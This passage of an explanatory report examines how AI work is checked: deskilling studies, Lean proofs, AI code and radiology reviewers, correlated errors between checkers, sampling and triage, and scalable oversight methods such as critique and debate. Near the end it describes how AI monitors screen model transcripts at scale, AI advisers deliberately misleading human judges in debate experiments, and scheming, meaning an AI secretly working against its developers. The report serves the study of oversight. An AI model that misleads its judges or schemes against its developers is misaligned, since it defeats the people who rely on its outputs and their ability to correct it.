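After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group performed significantly better or worse after using AI than before. The results suggest that any loss was smaller than the one in the Polish study. But the two studies used different measures, and some of the inexperienced doctors did few procedures in the last phase. The Norwegian doctors also knew they no longer had the software, which may have made them more alert than doctors who use it for some patients and not others.

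Both studies mainly concern people who already had the basic skill. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested how AI affects learning something new. It gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar Python library. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

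According to Anthropic, where the research took place, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. The largest gap was on debugging questions, which test the skill a reviewer of AI code needs most. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some participants spent much of their time writing questions to the assistant.

Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin identified six patterns of use from the screen recordings. Participants who asked for explanations, asked only about concepts, or had the AI write the code and then worked to understand it averaged between 65% and 86%. Those who left the coding or debugging to the AI averaged between 24% and 39%. However, participants chose their own approach, and the more curious or capable ones may have chosen to ask questions. The groups were also tiny, and a quiz straight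 after a single session can't measure what people would learn in a year on the job.

Other experiments also suggest that AI can help or hinder learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a 211-person experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. People who asked it to explain concepts kept the gain, while those who had it write text for them lost the gain without the assistant. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, AI help lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mostly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints.

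Employers and teachers can influence which of these habits beginners form. A hospital could have trainees write their own report before they see the AI's draft, and a software team could expect juniors to explain a change before anyone reviews it. Both use up some of the time that AI saves. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who learned colonoscopy with AI later performed better on quality measures than conventionally trained ones. With only six doctors, the study is weak evidence that AI can be part of good training.

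### Practice without the job

Simulated practice could replace some of the lost hands-on work. In the invented example, AI removed 3 of the 5 units of experience that hands-on work added each year, so 3 units of realistic simulated practice a year would keep the stock of experience at 100. AI could make this practice cheaper by generating cases suited to each learner. Reviewers could also learn which kinds of mistakes they tend to miss from planted errors, which Yin and colleagues proposed as a way to pay reviewers.

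Practice works best where someone knows the right answer. A radiology trainee can read thousands of old mammograms and find out immediately which women developed cancer. A trainee physician can't learn as easily from old visit notes, because nobody recorded what the notes left out. Catalini and colleagues also argue that simulation can bring people to the limits of current knowledge but not beyond, since AI could take over any task that people can simulate perfectly. This limit matters less for ordinary medicine or law, where a reviewer mostly needs to recognize known kinds of error in new cases.

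Somebody also has to pay for the practice. A junior lawyer who drafts briefs earns the firm money while learning, but one who practises on invented cases brings in none. The firm may decline to pay for that training if another firm can hire the lawyer afterwards.

### Whether fewer experts will be enough

The profession may not need as many experts in the future. In the invented example, half of the eventual decline in experience takes about 14 years, and AI may improve enough in that time to make much of today's checking unnecessary. Experts' corrections speed up that improvement, because developers can use them to train better systems. Catalini and colleagues call this the "codifier's curse", since experts help to automate their own work, but it also leaves fewer errors for the next generation to find.

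This is the best reason to doubt that a serious shortage is coming. But companies can't safely act on it until experts have confirmed that a system has become good enough. Those experts would have to repeat a test like the one on 352 drafts in Lijo's example for each new version. A few people could do this, but they would need to recognize errors that the AI and less experienced colleagues had missed. A profession that trains only a few beginners each year will have fewer such people to choose from.

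## Ways to reduce expert checking, and what each lets through

A profession that cannot train enough reviewers can try to use less of their time, but each way of doing so lets through a different kind of error. Programs and AI systems can do part of the checking. Experts can read only a random sample of the work or only the riskiest items, or they can check something once for everyone who will use it.

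### Mechanical checks

A mechanical check takes effort to set up but almost none to repeat. Programmers write a set of tests once, and a computer runs it on every new version of the program, but the tests cover only the inputs the programmers thought of. A law firm can have software look up every citation, though somebody still has to read the cases.

A formal proof covers every possible input. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, reports that in early 2026 a general-purpose AI system translated the compression library zlib into the language of the proof checker Lean, got the translation to pass the library's tests, and then proved the new code correct. Such a proof still depends on someone correctly stating what the program should do.

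In Lean, a small, trusted program called the kernel checks that each step of an untrusted proof is valid (Subramanian, *Lean*, lecture notes, 2026). Lean has had at least one bug that could have let a false proof through, but a small kernel is much easier to inspect than the proofs it checks.

In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 problems. The average result took as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. OpenAI had warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (*OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026), and it withdrew three papers the day after posting them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI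 withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, reports that none of the three papers had Lean code. A proof checker always catches sign errors, which a tired reader may miss. Somebody still has to read the proofs in the roughly 400 other papers without code.

For papers with code, an expert has to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem the paper announces. Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena shows a short Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of that version, but a mistake that makes a theorem weaker than intended is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a correct proof of the weaker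 statement.

For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with code, the code doesn't attempt the main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, so a reader who saw "checked in Lean" would have been wrong to assume that the check covered the conjecture.

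Confirming the statement can be a large job. The company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry that is famous for its long proof. The theorem's statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. An expert can skip the other 98% or so, but 5,600 lines of specialist definitions are still a lot to read. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

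With a proof checker, how much an expert has to check depends on the length of the statement, not the proof. Proof checkers help much less in medicine and law, because nobody can write a formal statement of what makes a visit note complete or an argument persuasive.

### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer can attempt judgements that no mechanical check can make. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the model DeepSeek-R1 as a proofreader. They planted 64 errors in 50 of 100 Chinese emergency radiology reports. The model found 61% of the errors at first and 84% after seeing six example reports. Two radiology residents found about 52% each, while fully qualified radiologists found between 69% and 94%.

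The model then read 800 real reports and correctly identified 117 errors. Only 56.5% of its warnings were right, so it also raised about 90 false alarms. Checking only the warnings could still save a lot of time. Reading all 800 reports would take about 24 hours at the 109 seconds per report that human readers took, while checking about 207 warnings would take three and a half hours if each took a minute. These figures do not include the number of errors the model missed in the 800 reports. *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models* tested the same model on real errors, and it found 83% to 89% of them.

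DeepSeek-R1 read only the text of each report, so it could detect a switch from the left hand to the right, or from centimetres to millimetres, but not a fracture that the radiologist had never described. An AI draft that misses a fracture may still be internally consistent, so these detection rates probably overstate how well a text-only proofreader would do on AI drafts.

AI reviewers are already common in software. According to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, Copilot performs more than one in five code reviews on GitHub. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 84% of pull requests written by AI agents in popular projects had either no recorded review or a review by agents alone, though some maintainers may have looked at the code without leaving a comment.

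*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.02 million reviewed pull requests in 207 open-source projects. It compares reviews from before generative AI with later ones in which language models commented on the code, and with the most recent ones, in which agents could also explore the project and run tools. The time to a decision fell from 8.5 to 6.0 days per thousand changed lines in projects that adopted AI reviewers gradually, and from 10.4 to 5.9 in projects that moved quickly to agents. It did not change significantly in projects that had relied heavily on the earlier language models.

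Part of the improvement may come from how the researchers measured it. Dividing review time by the number of lines makes reviews of larger changes look faster, and agents tended to take part in those reviews. Much else about programming changed over those years.

Review quality did not improve, but the study measured it by six warning signs in the review process and did not count the bugs that got through. Between 78% and 94% of pull requests reviewed with language models or agents had at least one warning sign, compared with 69% to 76% of those reviewed only by people. The higher rate came mainly from "review buddies", a sign that appears when one reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests. Any AI tool that reads every change will trigger it. So the study is good evidence that AI reviewers can speed up decisions, but weak evidence about whether they make code better or worse.

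AI review comments also need checking. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), the same research group analyzed 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects. Programmers adopted AI agents' suggestions less often than people's. More than half of the AI suggestions they did not adopt were either wrong or addressed problems the programmers had solved another way.

### When two checkers miss the same errors

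A second checker is useful only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Imagine that 10% of drafts are wrong and that two AI checkers each catch 80% of the errors. The first leaves 2% of drafts wrong. If the second checker's misses are independent of the first's, it catches 80% of the remaining errors, leaving 0.4% of drafts wrong. If it catches only half of them, 1% stay wrong. Misses that overlap like this are called *correlated errors*.

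Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the two checkers miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the errors, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, they both miss a share

m₁m₂ + ρ·√(m₁(1 − m₁)·m₂(1 − m₂)).

The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second is the extra overlap that occurs because the checkers make similar mistakes. When each checker misses 20%, the formula becomes 0.04 + 0.16ρ. The table applies it to the invented example, using two correlations that Gorbett and colleagues measured.

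| Correlation between misses (ρ) | Errors that both miss | Drafts still wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4% | 0.4% |
| 0.26 (models from different families) | 8.2% | 0.8% |
| 0.36 (models from the same family) | 9.8% | 1.0% |
| 1 (identical misses) | 20% | 2% |

The measured values come from 15 openly available models that judged whether simple claims were true. The researchers read these judgements from the models' internal activity. Using a checker from a different developer, as people often recommend, made little difference to how often both models accepted a false claim. The rate was 8.9% for mixed pairs and 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another way of reading the judgements, the mixed pairs did slightly worse.

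In the invented example, the second checker's accuracy matters more than its family. Replacing it with a checker from another family lowers the share of drafts still wrong from about 1.0% to 0.8%. Replacing it with one from the same family that misses 10% of errors instead of 20% lowers the share to about 0.6%.

Adding more checkers soon stops helping. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made their nine votes equivalent to about two independent ones. The best single model roughly matched or beat the whole panel. Some of the "errors" may reflect ambiguous sentences, since the correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. Human annotators' mistakes overlapped too, but their votes were equivalent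 to between four and six independent ones on the same measure.

Better models seem to make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. The overlap was larger among more accurate models, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend. For open-ended tasks, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that correlations between pairs of models understate how often all the models fail at once by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3.

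Similar mistakes do less damage when checkers make few of them. In the example, two checkers that each miss 5% of errors would leave about 0.3% of drafts wrong, even if their misses had a correlation of 0.6. That is fewer than two independent checkers would leave if each missed 20%. Better models can therefore leave fewer drafts wrong even as the second opinion adds less. But agreement between two such models is weak evidence that a particular draft is right.

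A person can also miss the same things as an AI. The British mammogram readers, for example, overlooked cancers that the software had not flagged. Zhong's group describes code reviews in which a person replied to an agent's summary with one short comment, such as "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me." Hiding the AI's opinion until the person has finished would keep the two checks more independent, but would lose much of the time saved.

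Asking models about pairs of opposite claims can expose some of their shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues used pairs such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. This test caught between 30% and 78% of the errors that two models shared in their written answers. It cannot catch models that accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent. Critique and debate, in which AI systems try to expose each other's mistakes, have the same limit when both systems share a false belief.

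### Reading a random sample

An organization can also have an expert check a few items properly and use the result to judge the rest. If a share q of all items have a particular fault, the chance that a random sample of n items includes no items with that fault is (1 − q)ⁿ, so the chance that it includes at least one is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

| How common the fault is | Chance of seeing it in 300 items | Items needed for a 95% chance |
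|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |

An expert who spends half an hour on each item can check a sample of 300 in 150 hours, or about a month of work. A sample of that size is enough to notice a common problem, however many items there are. A software company could use one to find out whether its unreviewed pull requests contain many serious bugs. A hospital system that produces a million notes a year could not use one to find a fatal error that occurs once in 100,000 notes, even though that error would reach about ten patients a year.

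The formula assumes that the expert recognizes every fault. If the expert finds only a share d, the chance of finding a fault falls to 1 − (1 − q·d)ⁿ. A reviewer who finds a third of the errors, like the physicians who checked AI-drafted patient messages, would have only a 63% chance of finding a fault that occurs in 1% of items after checking 300. A clean sample is more reassuring when the expert takes longer over each item than reviewers do in everyday work.

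Checking a sample of drafts shows how common errors are but removes few of them. If an expert checks 300 of 30,000 drafts, about 99% of the faulty ones remain unread. Sampling can remove more errors when the software repeats the same mistake. For example, if one sampled note shows that an AI scribe confuses two drugs with similar names, a program can search every other note for those names, and the vendor can fix the cause.

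### Sorting by risk

*Triage* means checking each item as thoroughly as its risk warrants. Anwar's *The Verification Bottleneck* reports on a talk about AI-drafted documents for drug regulators. A reviewer can look over the ethics section of a clinical study report quickly because it is mostly standard text. The summary of whether the drug works deserves a full review because it requires careful judgement about the data. In the Swedish mammography trial, software decided which images got a second reader.

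Sorting could greatly reduce expert checking if it is done well. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 drafts are wrong, and a team can read only 3,000 drafts and finds 80% of the errors in those it reads.

| How the team chooses what to read | Wrong drafts among those read | Errors found | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 300 | 240 | 760 |
| A rule that picks out 70% of the wrong drafts | 700 | 560 | 440 |
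| A rule that picks out 90% of the wrong drafts | 900 | 720 | 280 |
| Reads all 10,000 | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |

With the better rule, the team finds 90% of the errors it would find by reading everything, in 30% of the time. It may find more than that, because reviewers catch a larger share of errors when errors are common, as they are in the drafts the team reads. But the rule has to account for how much harm an error could do, as well as how likely a draft is to contain one. Otherwise, the 100 wrong drafts the team leaves unread could include every one with a fatal dose.

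An expert can read less by checking only the items on which AI checkers disagree. In Kohli's test, all nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, so skipping those would have cut the reading by about a third. Disagreement was a useful signal, since the panel's majority answer was wrong on 37% of the other 681 items, while the unanimous answer was wrong on 29 of the 319. But skipping the unanimous items would have let those 29 errors through, and if the models had made independent mistakes, we would expect practically no errors among those items.

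A rule can also fail when the work changes. Gorbett and colleagues took claims that two models had both accepted and trained a detector to rank them by how likely they were to be false. Given one false and one true claim, it ranked the false one as riskier 82% of the time on familiar datasets and about 65% on new ones. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. A hospital that tunes its rule on last year's notes should therefore test it again after the vendor updates the scribe software.

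The only way to know what the rule misses is to read some of the items it marked as safe. In the example above, the better rule leaves 100 wrong drafts among 7,000 unread ones, and the worse rule leaves 300. A reviewer who checks 300 of the unread drafts and finds 80% of the errors would find three or four with the better rule and about ten with the worse one, which is enough of a difference to notice that a rule has got worse. To limit the prevalence effect, the reviewer should read these drafts mixed with some from the high-risk pile, without knowing which are which.

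AI companies use triage on a much larger scale to watch their own systems. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that at Anthropic, AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, other software filters and summarizes the flagged cases, and people read about 50. The monitors flag only one or two transcripts in a thousand, so they must screen 50 to 100 million a week. A kind of misbehaviour that occurred once in 100,000 transcripts would therefore happen 500 to 1,000 times a week. If the monitors failed to recognize it, people reading 300 transcripts at random would almost certainly miss it too.

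### Checking before the expert does

A team can require authors to check AI work before they pass it on. For a pull request, the author could have to explain the purpose of the change, show how they tested it and answer questions without asking the agent. Checking should take the author less time than it takes a reviewer, because the author knows what the change is for. The requirement also limits how quickly authors can submit changes, because they have to understand each one first.

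There is little evidence that such rules work. People can easily sign a declaration without doing the check, and cURL's AI disclosure rule failed when reporters stopped admitting they used AI. In the survey by Newman's group, reviewers more often met authors who could not explain their own changes than they had before AI. Reviewers can refuse to review a change until its author can explain it, which is harder to evade than a form but takes some of their time.

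An author's check cannot replace an independent one, since the author may overlook the same thing twice. *The Verification Bottleneck* recommends that different people draft and verify. This works well alongside a check by the author, which removes the obvious faults and leaves the second person more time for the rest.

When many people use the same material, one expert can check it for all of them. In *Verified, not generated*, Dang and Nguyen (2026) studied a first-year economics course at a British university with 85 students a year. For one half of the course, a lecturer used AI to make podcasts, lists of common questions and study guides. A teaching assistant compared every item with the course documents and revised or regenerated whatever was vague or wrong. The first drafts were not good enough to release, so checking and fixing them took real work, but the 85 students did not each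 have to do it.

The researchers compared exam marks for this half of the course with marks for the other half and for both halves the year before. The materials were associated with an extra 2.34 marks out of 50. The share of marks below 60%, an important boundary for British degrees, fell by 24.7 percentage points. About three quarters of the average gain came from the lowest-scoring fifth, which makes sense if weaker students are the least able to spot errors themselves.

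The study had no group that received unchecked AI materials, so the students may have benefited from having extra materials rather than from the checking. They may also have moved revision time from one half of the course to the other. The result shows that checking once for a whole class is practical, but not how much the checking contributed.

One shared check should take far less time than many separate ones. In the invented visit-note example, where a missed error wastes 1,000 minutes, the best check took about seven and a half minutes. If 85 people each made that check on the same document, they would spend more than ten hours in total. If one person checks it for everyone, a missed error wastes 85 times as much time, but on Lijo's search curve the best check grows only to about 16 minutes. This optimistically assumes that a reviewer can find nearly every error by looking a little longer,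 but even a two-hour check would save most of the time.

Lean users benefit from the same idea. Lean's main library, Mathlib, contains definitions that experts have already checked, so a theorem that uses only those definitions can have a short statement that is quick to check. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem, currently needs more than 10,000 extra lines because Mathlib lacks some of the necessary concepts. Once experts add and check those concepts, later users won't have to.

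With shared checking, however, an error that the one expert misses reaches every user, and users may trust the label and stop looking for errors. In interviews, though, Dang and Nguyen's students said the label was a reason to use the materials, but not a reason to stop questioning them. Shared checking also cannot help with work that has only one user. A visit note, for example, concerns a single patient, and no earlier check can confirm what that patient said.

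### Planted errors

To choose between these methods, an organization needs to know what share of errors its reviewers catch. Everyday work does not show this, because a reviewer who finds four errors in a week may have missed one or 36. The organization can measure the detection rate by planting known errors among ordinary items. If it adds 50 faulty drafts and the reviewer catches 40, the rate is about 80%.

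For decades, airports have used software to insert images of guns or knives into X-rays of passengers' bags, and have told screeners afterwards that the threats were not real. The airport learns how many of these fake threats each screener finds, and the screener stays in practice at spotting objects that almost never appear in real luggage.

The radiology proofreading study used planted errors to compare people with a model, and found large differences between readers who do the same job. A hospital could use the method continuously, but measuring each reviewer would take a long time. If a reviewer catches 80% of 50 planted errors, their true rate could easily be anywhere from about 70% to 90%. Collecting those 50 results takes ten weeks if the reviewer reads 100 drafts a week and one in 20 contains a planted error. Results for a whole department would accumulate much faster.

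Planted errors also weaken the prevalence effect, so checkers may catch a larger share of errors during the test than they did before it. A one-off test could therefore overstate their usual catch rate, but a permanent program benefits from the increase.

The hardest part is making the planted errors realistic. Swapping "left" and "right" is easy, but it creates a contradiction that is also fairly easy to find. AI drafts more often leave something out or state something plausible but false. The best source is therefore real AI errors that reviewers missed and someone discovered later. In radiology, these could come from cancers that became visible on the next scan, and in law, from briefs whose errors opponents exposed.

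## What scalable oversight asks of human judges

Planting errors works only if somebody already knows the right answer. AI developers also want to train systems on work where nobody does, such as a new research plan or a long argument about a disputed question. A person has to judge which outputs are good, and training makes the system produce more of whatever that person approved. If a rater keeps missing the same kind of error, the system learns to make it, so the harm can reach well beyond the one patient put at risk when a physician misses an error in a note.

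### How human judgement enters training

Developers often ask people to compare answers. A model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. After many such choices, the developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. The reward model gives each answer a score. In the usual formula, the chance that a person prefers answer A, with score a, to answer B, with score b, is

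1/(1 + exp(−(a − b))).

If the reward model scores one answer a point higher than another, people should prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and if the gap is two points, 88%. The main model is then trained to write answers that score well. People rate a sample once, and the reward model can score millions of further answers, so each answer takes very little expert time. But if raters split evenly between two answers, the reward model learns to score them equally, even if one contains a dangerous error that hardly anyone noticed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes human labels as expensive and machine labels as brittle or open to exploitation.

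An expert can instead write a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each, and let an AI system grade answers against it. For HealthBench, a 2025 test of medical conversations, OpenAI had 262 physicians write 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, about ten per conversation. A rubric helps catch omissions because it lists what an answer should include, but it doesn't help catch harmful statements that the physician did not foresee.

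Experts also write questions with definite answers, which a program can mark. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is one such test, with 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects. According to Epoch AI, nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions and competed for $500,000 in prizes. That is $200 per question in the final set, not counting the time of contributors who won nothing.

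### How often experts agree with the answer key

A second expert often disagrees with the first. In 2023, Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry. Other experts in the same subject agreed with the answer key about 65% of the time, or 74% after the researchers discounted mistakes that the experts recognized afterwards. Skilled people from other fields spent more than half an hour on each question with full access to the web and got 34% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

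Clever outsiders given half an hour scored nine percentage points above guessing. Asking more experts improves accuracy, but slowly. If each expert is right 65% of the time on a yes-or-no question and they make independent mistakes, a majority of three is right 72% of the time and a majority of nine 83%. Experts who learned from the same textbooks will share some mistakes, so the real gain is smaller.

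The reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam had much less time. They spent an estimated three to five minutes per question, according to Phan and colleagues, and could skip checks that would have taken longer. In July 2025, the research organization FutureHouse reported that published evidence conflicted with about 29% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) then audited the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. They accepted 668 questions (27%) as written, repaired 1,143 (46%), and could not settle the remaining 689 (28%).

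These figures don't mean that 73% of the answers were wrong, because some repairs fixed the wording of a question or the explanation, and the auditors classed questions as unsettled if their subjects lack firm standards of proof. The auditors also work for Alibaba, which develops models that the exam is used to compare. Still, the repairs show how much more work a proper check takes than the original one did. Two independent teams of experts proposed corrections to each faulty question, and a third group chose between them.

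Wrong answer keys matter more as models improve. If 10% of keys are wrong and a model answers half of the questions correctly, about one in eleven of the answers marked wrong is right. If the model answers 95% correctly, that share rises to about two thirds. Zhai and colleagues found that eight leading models scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher on the questions with a faulty statement or key after experts repaired them. The exam's makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, which the testing company Artificial Analysis was using by October 2026.

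### Four ways to make the judge's job easier

Each of the four main scalable oversight methods targets a different part of the checking cost.

| Method | What the person still decides | Cost the method tries to cut |
|---|---|---|
| AI critique | Whether each alleged fault is real, and whether the list is complete | Searching for errors |
| Debate | Which of two opposing arguments is right | Reading and understanding the whole work |
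| Splitting the task | Whether each part is right, and whether the parts add up | The time and expertise that each judgement takes |
| Training on a weaker judge's labels | Whether the strong model learned the right lesson | Expert labels for the hardest work |

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production, so the evidence comes mostly from experiments.

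Many of those experiments use a design called sandwiching, in which the model is more able than the participants but less able than experts. Non-experts work with the model's help, and experts take no part until the researchers compare the non-experts' answers with theirs. If the answers are close, the method has replaced some of the experts' work. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried the simplest version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants' only help was a chat with an unreliable AI assistant while they answered exam questions or questions about a long story they had little time to read. They did substantially better than the model alone and better than they had done unaided. They evidently rejected some of the assistant's mistakes, but the questions were multiple-choice, so they could compare a few fixed options instead of looking for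 a fault that could be anywhere.

### Critiques

In the critique method, one model does the work, and the same model or another lists possible faults. A person then decides whether each one is real. In Lijo's search model, a good critique lowers k, the average time to find an error, because the person no longer has to search the whole text. Confirming a fault takes as long as before, and false alarms add to the work.

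In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI report that people found about 50% more flaws in a summary when they saw model-written critiques of it. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues trained a model called CriticGPT to criticize code. They report that such critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also invented problems. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer invented ones, so they helped mainly by rejecting false alarms.

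A critique helps least with errors the critic overlooks, and it may make people worse at finding them. The British mammogram readers found far fewer of the cancers their software had failed to flag. After dealing with the faults a critique lists, a rater could easily assume there are no others.

### Debate

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018. Two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, each responding to what the other has written, and a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. In training, the winner gets the reward. The proposal depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose. If one debater claims that a court decision supports an argument, the other can quote the sentence in which the court rejected it, so the judge reads one sentence instead of the whole decision.

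Early experiments with human judges were encouraging. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues asked people questions about stories they had not read. Human debaters who had the story argued for opposite answers and could show the judge short quotations from it. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing from a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models. People judging those debates were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who answered without help.

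As noted in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as a judge in the single-adviser baseline, and so is a physician with an AI-drafted note or a lawyer with an AI-drafted brief. Many of the judges' errors in the 2023 experiment occurred because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. However, an adviser who tries to mislead in half of all cases is much worse than an ordinary AI draft.

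The newest experiment with human judges had less impressive results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Participants picked between a true statement and a false one, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words, so a judge could read the debate in about two and a half minutes. The full study had 507 participants in five conditions, and the researchers also tested AI judges.

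| Judge | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, after a single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, votes weighted by confidence, after a debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, after a debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The percentages in the top row mean that 38 of 92 people were right at first and 53 were right afterwards, an improvement that is unlikely to be due to chance. But they started below 50% partly because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to hold a false belief about the topic. Their final score was only a little better than guessing. If all 92 had answered by tossing a coin, there would have been about a 9% chance of at least 53 being right. The difference between the final scores after a debate and after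 a single adviser could also be due to chance. Debate evidently corrected some mistaken people, but labels that are right 58% of the time are a poor basis for training.

Developers could get more accurate labels from the same judges by collecting extra judgements and keeping only the confident ones. After a debate, 28% of judges rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, and 75% of those judges were right. Keeping only their labels would mean paying for between three and four judgements per usable label. Discussing the debate in groups took judges more time and did not make them more accurate.

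Debate could also use an AI judge, which would remove the cost of human judging. The mixed results for AI judges are a reason for caution. Claude Sonnet 4's decline could be due to chance, but Gemma's could not, and Gemma ended up no better than random guessing.

### Splitting a task into parts

A person who cannot judge a 50-page safety report may be able to check one calculation in it. Splitting methods divide the work until each part is small enough to check, then combine the answers. In recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, people first train AI helpers on simple evaluations. The helpers then assist people in evaluating harder work, and people use those evaluations to train better helpers for the next level. Developers can also ask people to label each step of a solution instead of only the result, then train a model on those labels to score steps.

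*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) compares these methods and concludes that it is too early to rank them for AI agents in production. Scoring each step has worked best in mathematics and code, where a step is often right or wrong on its own, but open-ended work seldom has such clear labels.

Small errors accumulate when a conclusion depends on every part. If a report has 20 parts and the person judges each one correctly 98% of the time, all 20 judgements are correct only 67% of the time. Repeating checks can compensate for this. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* states its guarantees in terms of how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. If a check passes a false claim 20% of the time and the person makes a mistake in carrying it out 10% of the time, a false claim gets through one round at most 30% of the time and through three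 independent rounds at most 2.7%. But someone who misunderstands the claim will probably misunderstand it in all three rounds, in which case repeating the check doesn't help.

When a difficult judgment is split into parts, some parts may remain as hard as the whole. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how relevant one experiment is to whether an AI system is scheming, meaning secretly working against its developers. Experts may disagree about that, and a wrong answer could invalidate any safety assessment that cites the experiment. Splitting is still worthwhile if each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole, but nobody yet knows how often that is true for alignment research.

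### Learning from a weaker judge

The fourth method allows for mistakes by the judge. In experiments on weak-to-strong generalization, a small model stands in for the human. Researchers train it on correct answers, have it label new questions, and train a much stronger model on those imperfect labels. They then test the strong model against the true answers. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the aim as finding out whether the strong model can outperform its weak supervisor.

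A weaker supervisor can train a stronger model to outperform it, at least on some tasks. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2. They used a method that let GPT-4 disagree with the labels when it was confident, and it performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. GPT-4 presumably already had the relevant knowledge from its earlier training, so the labels only had to indicate which task to do.

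The method could reduce the need for expert labels on the hardest work, but that depends on the kind of mistakes the judge makes. If a judge mislabels one visit note in ten at random, a strong model can learn the pattern in the other nine and ignore the errors. If the judge approves every note that omits an allergy, the model may learn that omitting allergies is fine. Human reviewers miss omissions in this consistent way. Someone also has to decide whether the trained model has learned the intended rule, which again means judging work that is too hard for the judge.

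### Overseeing stronger systems

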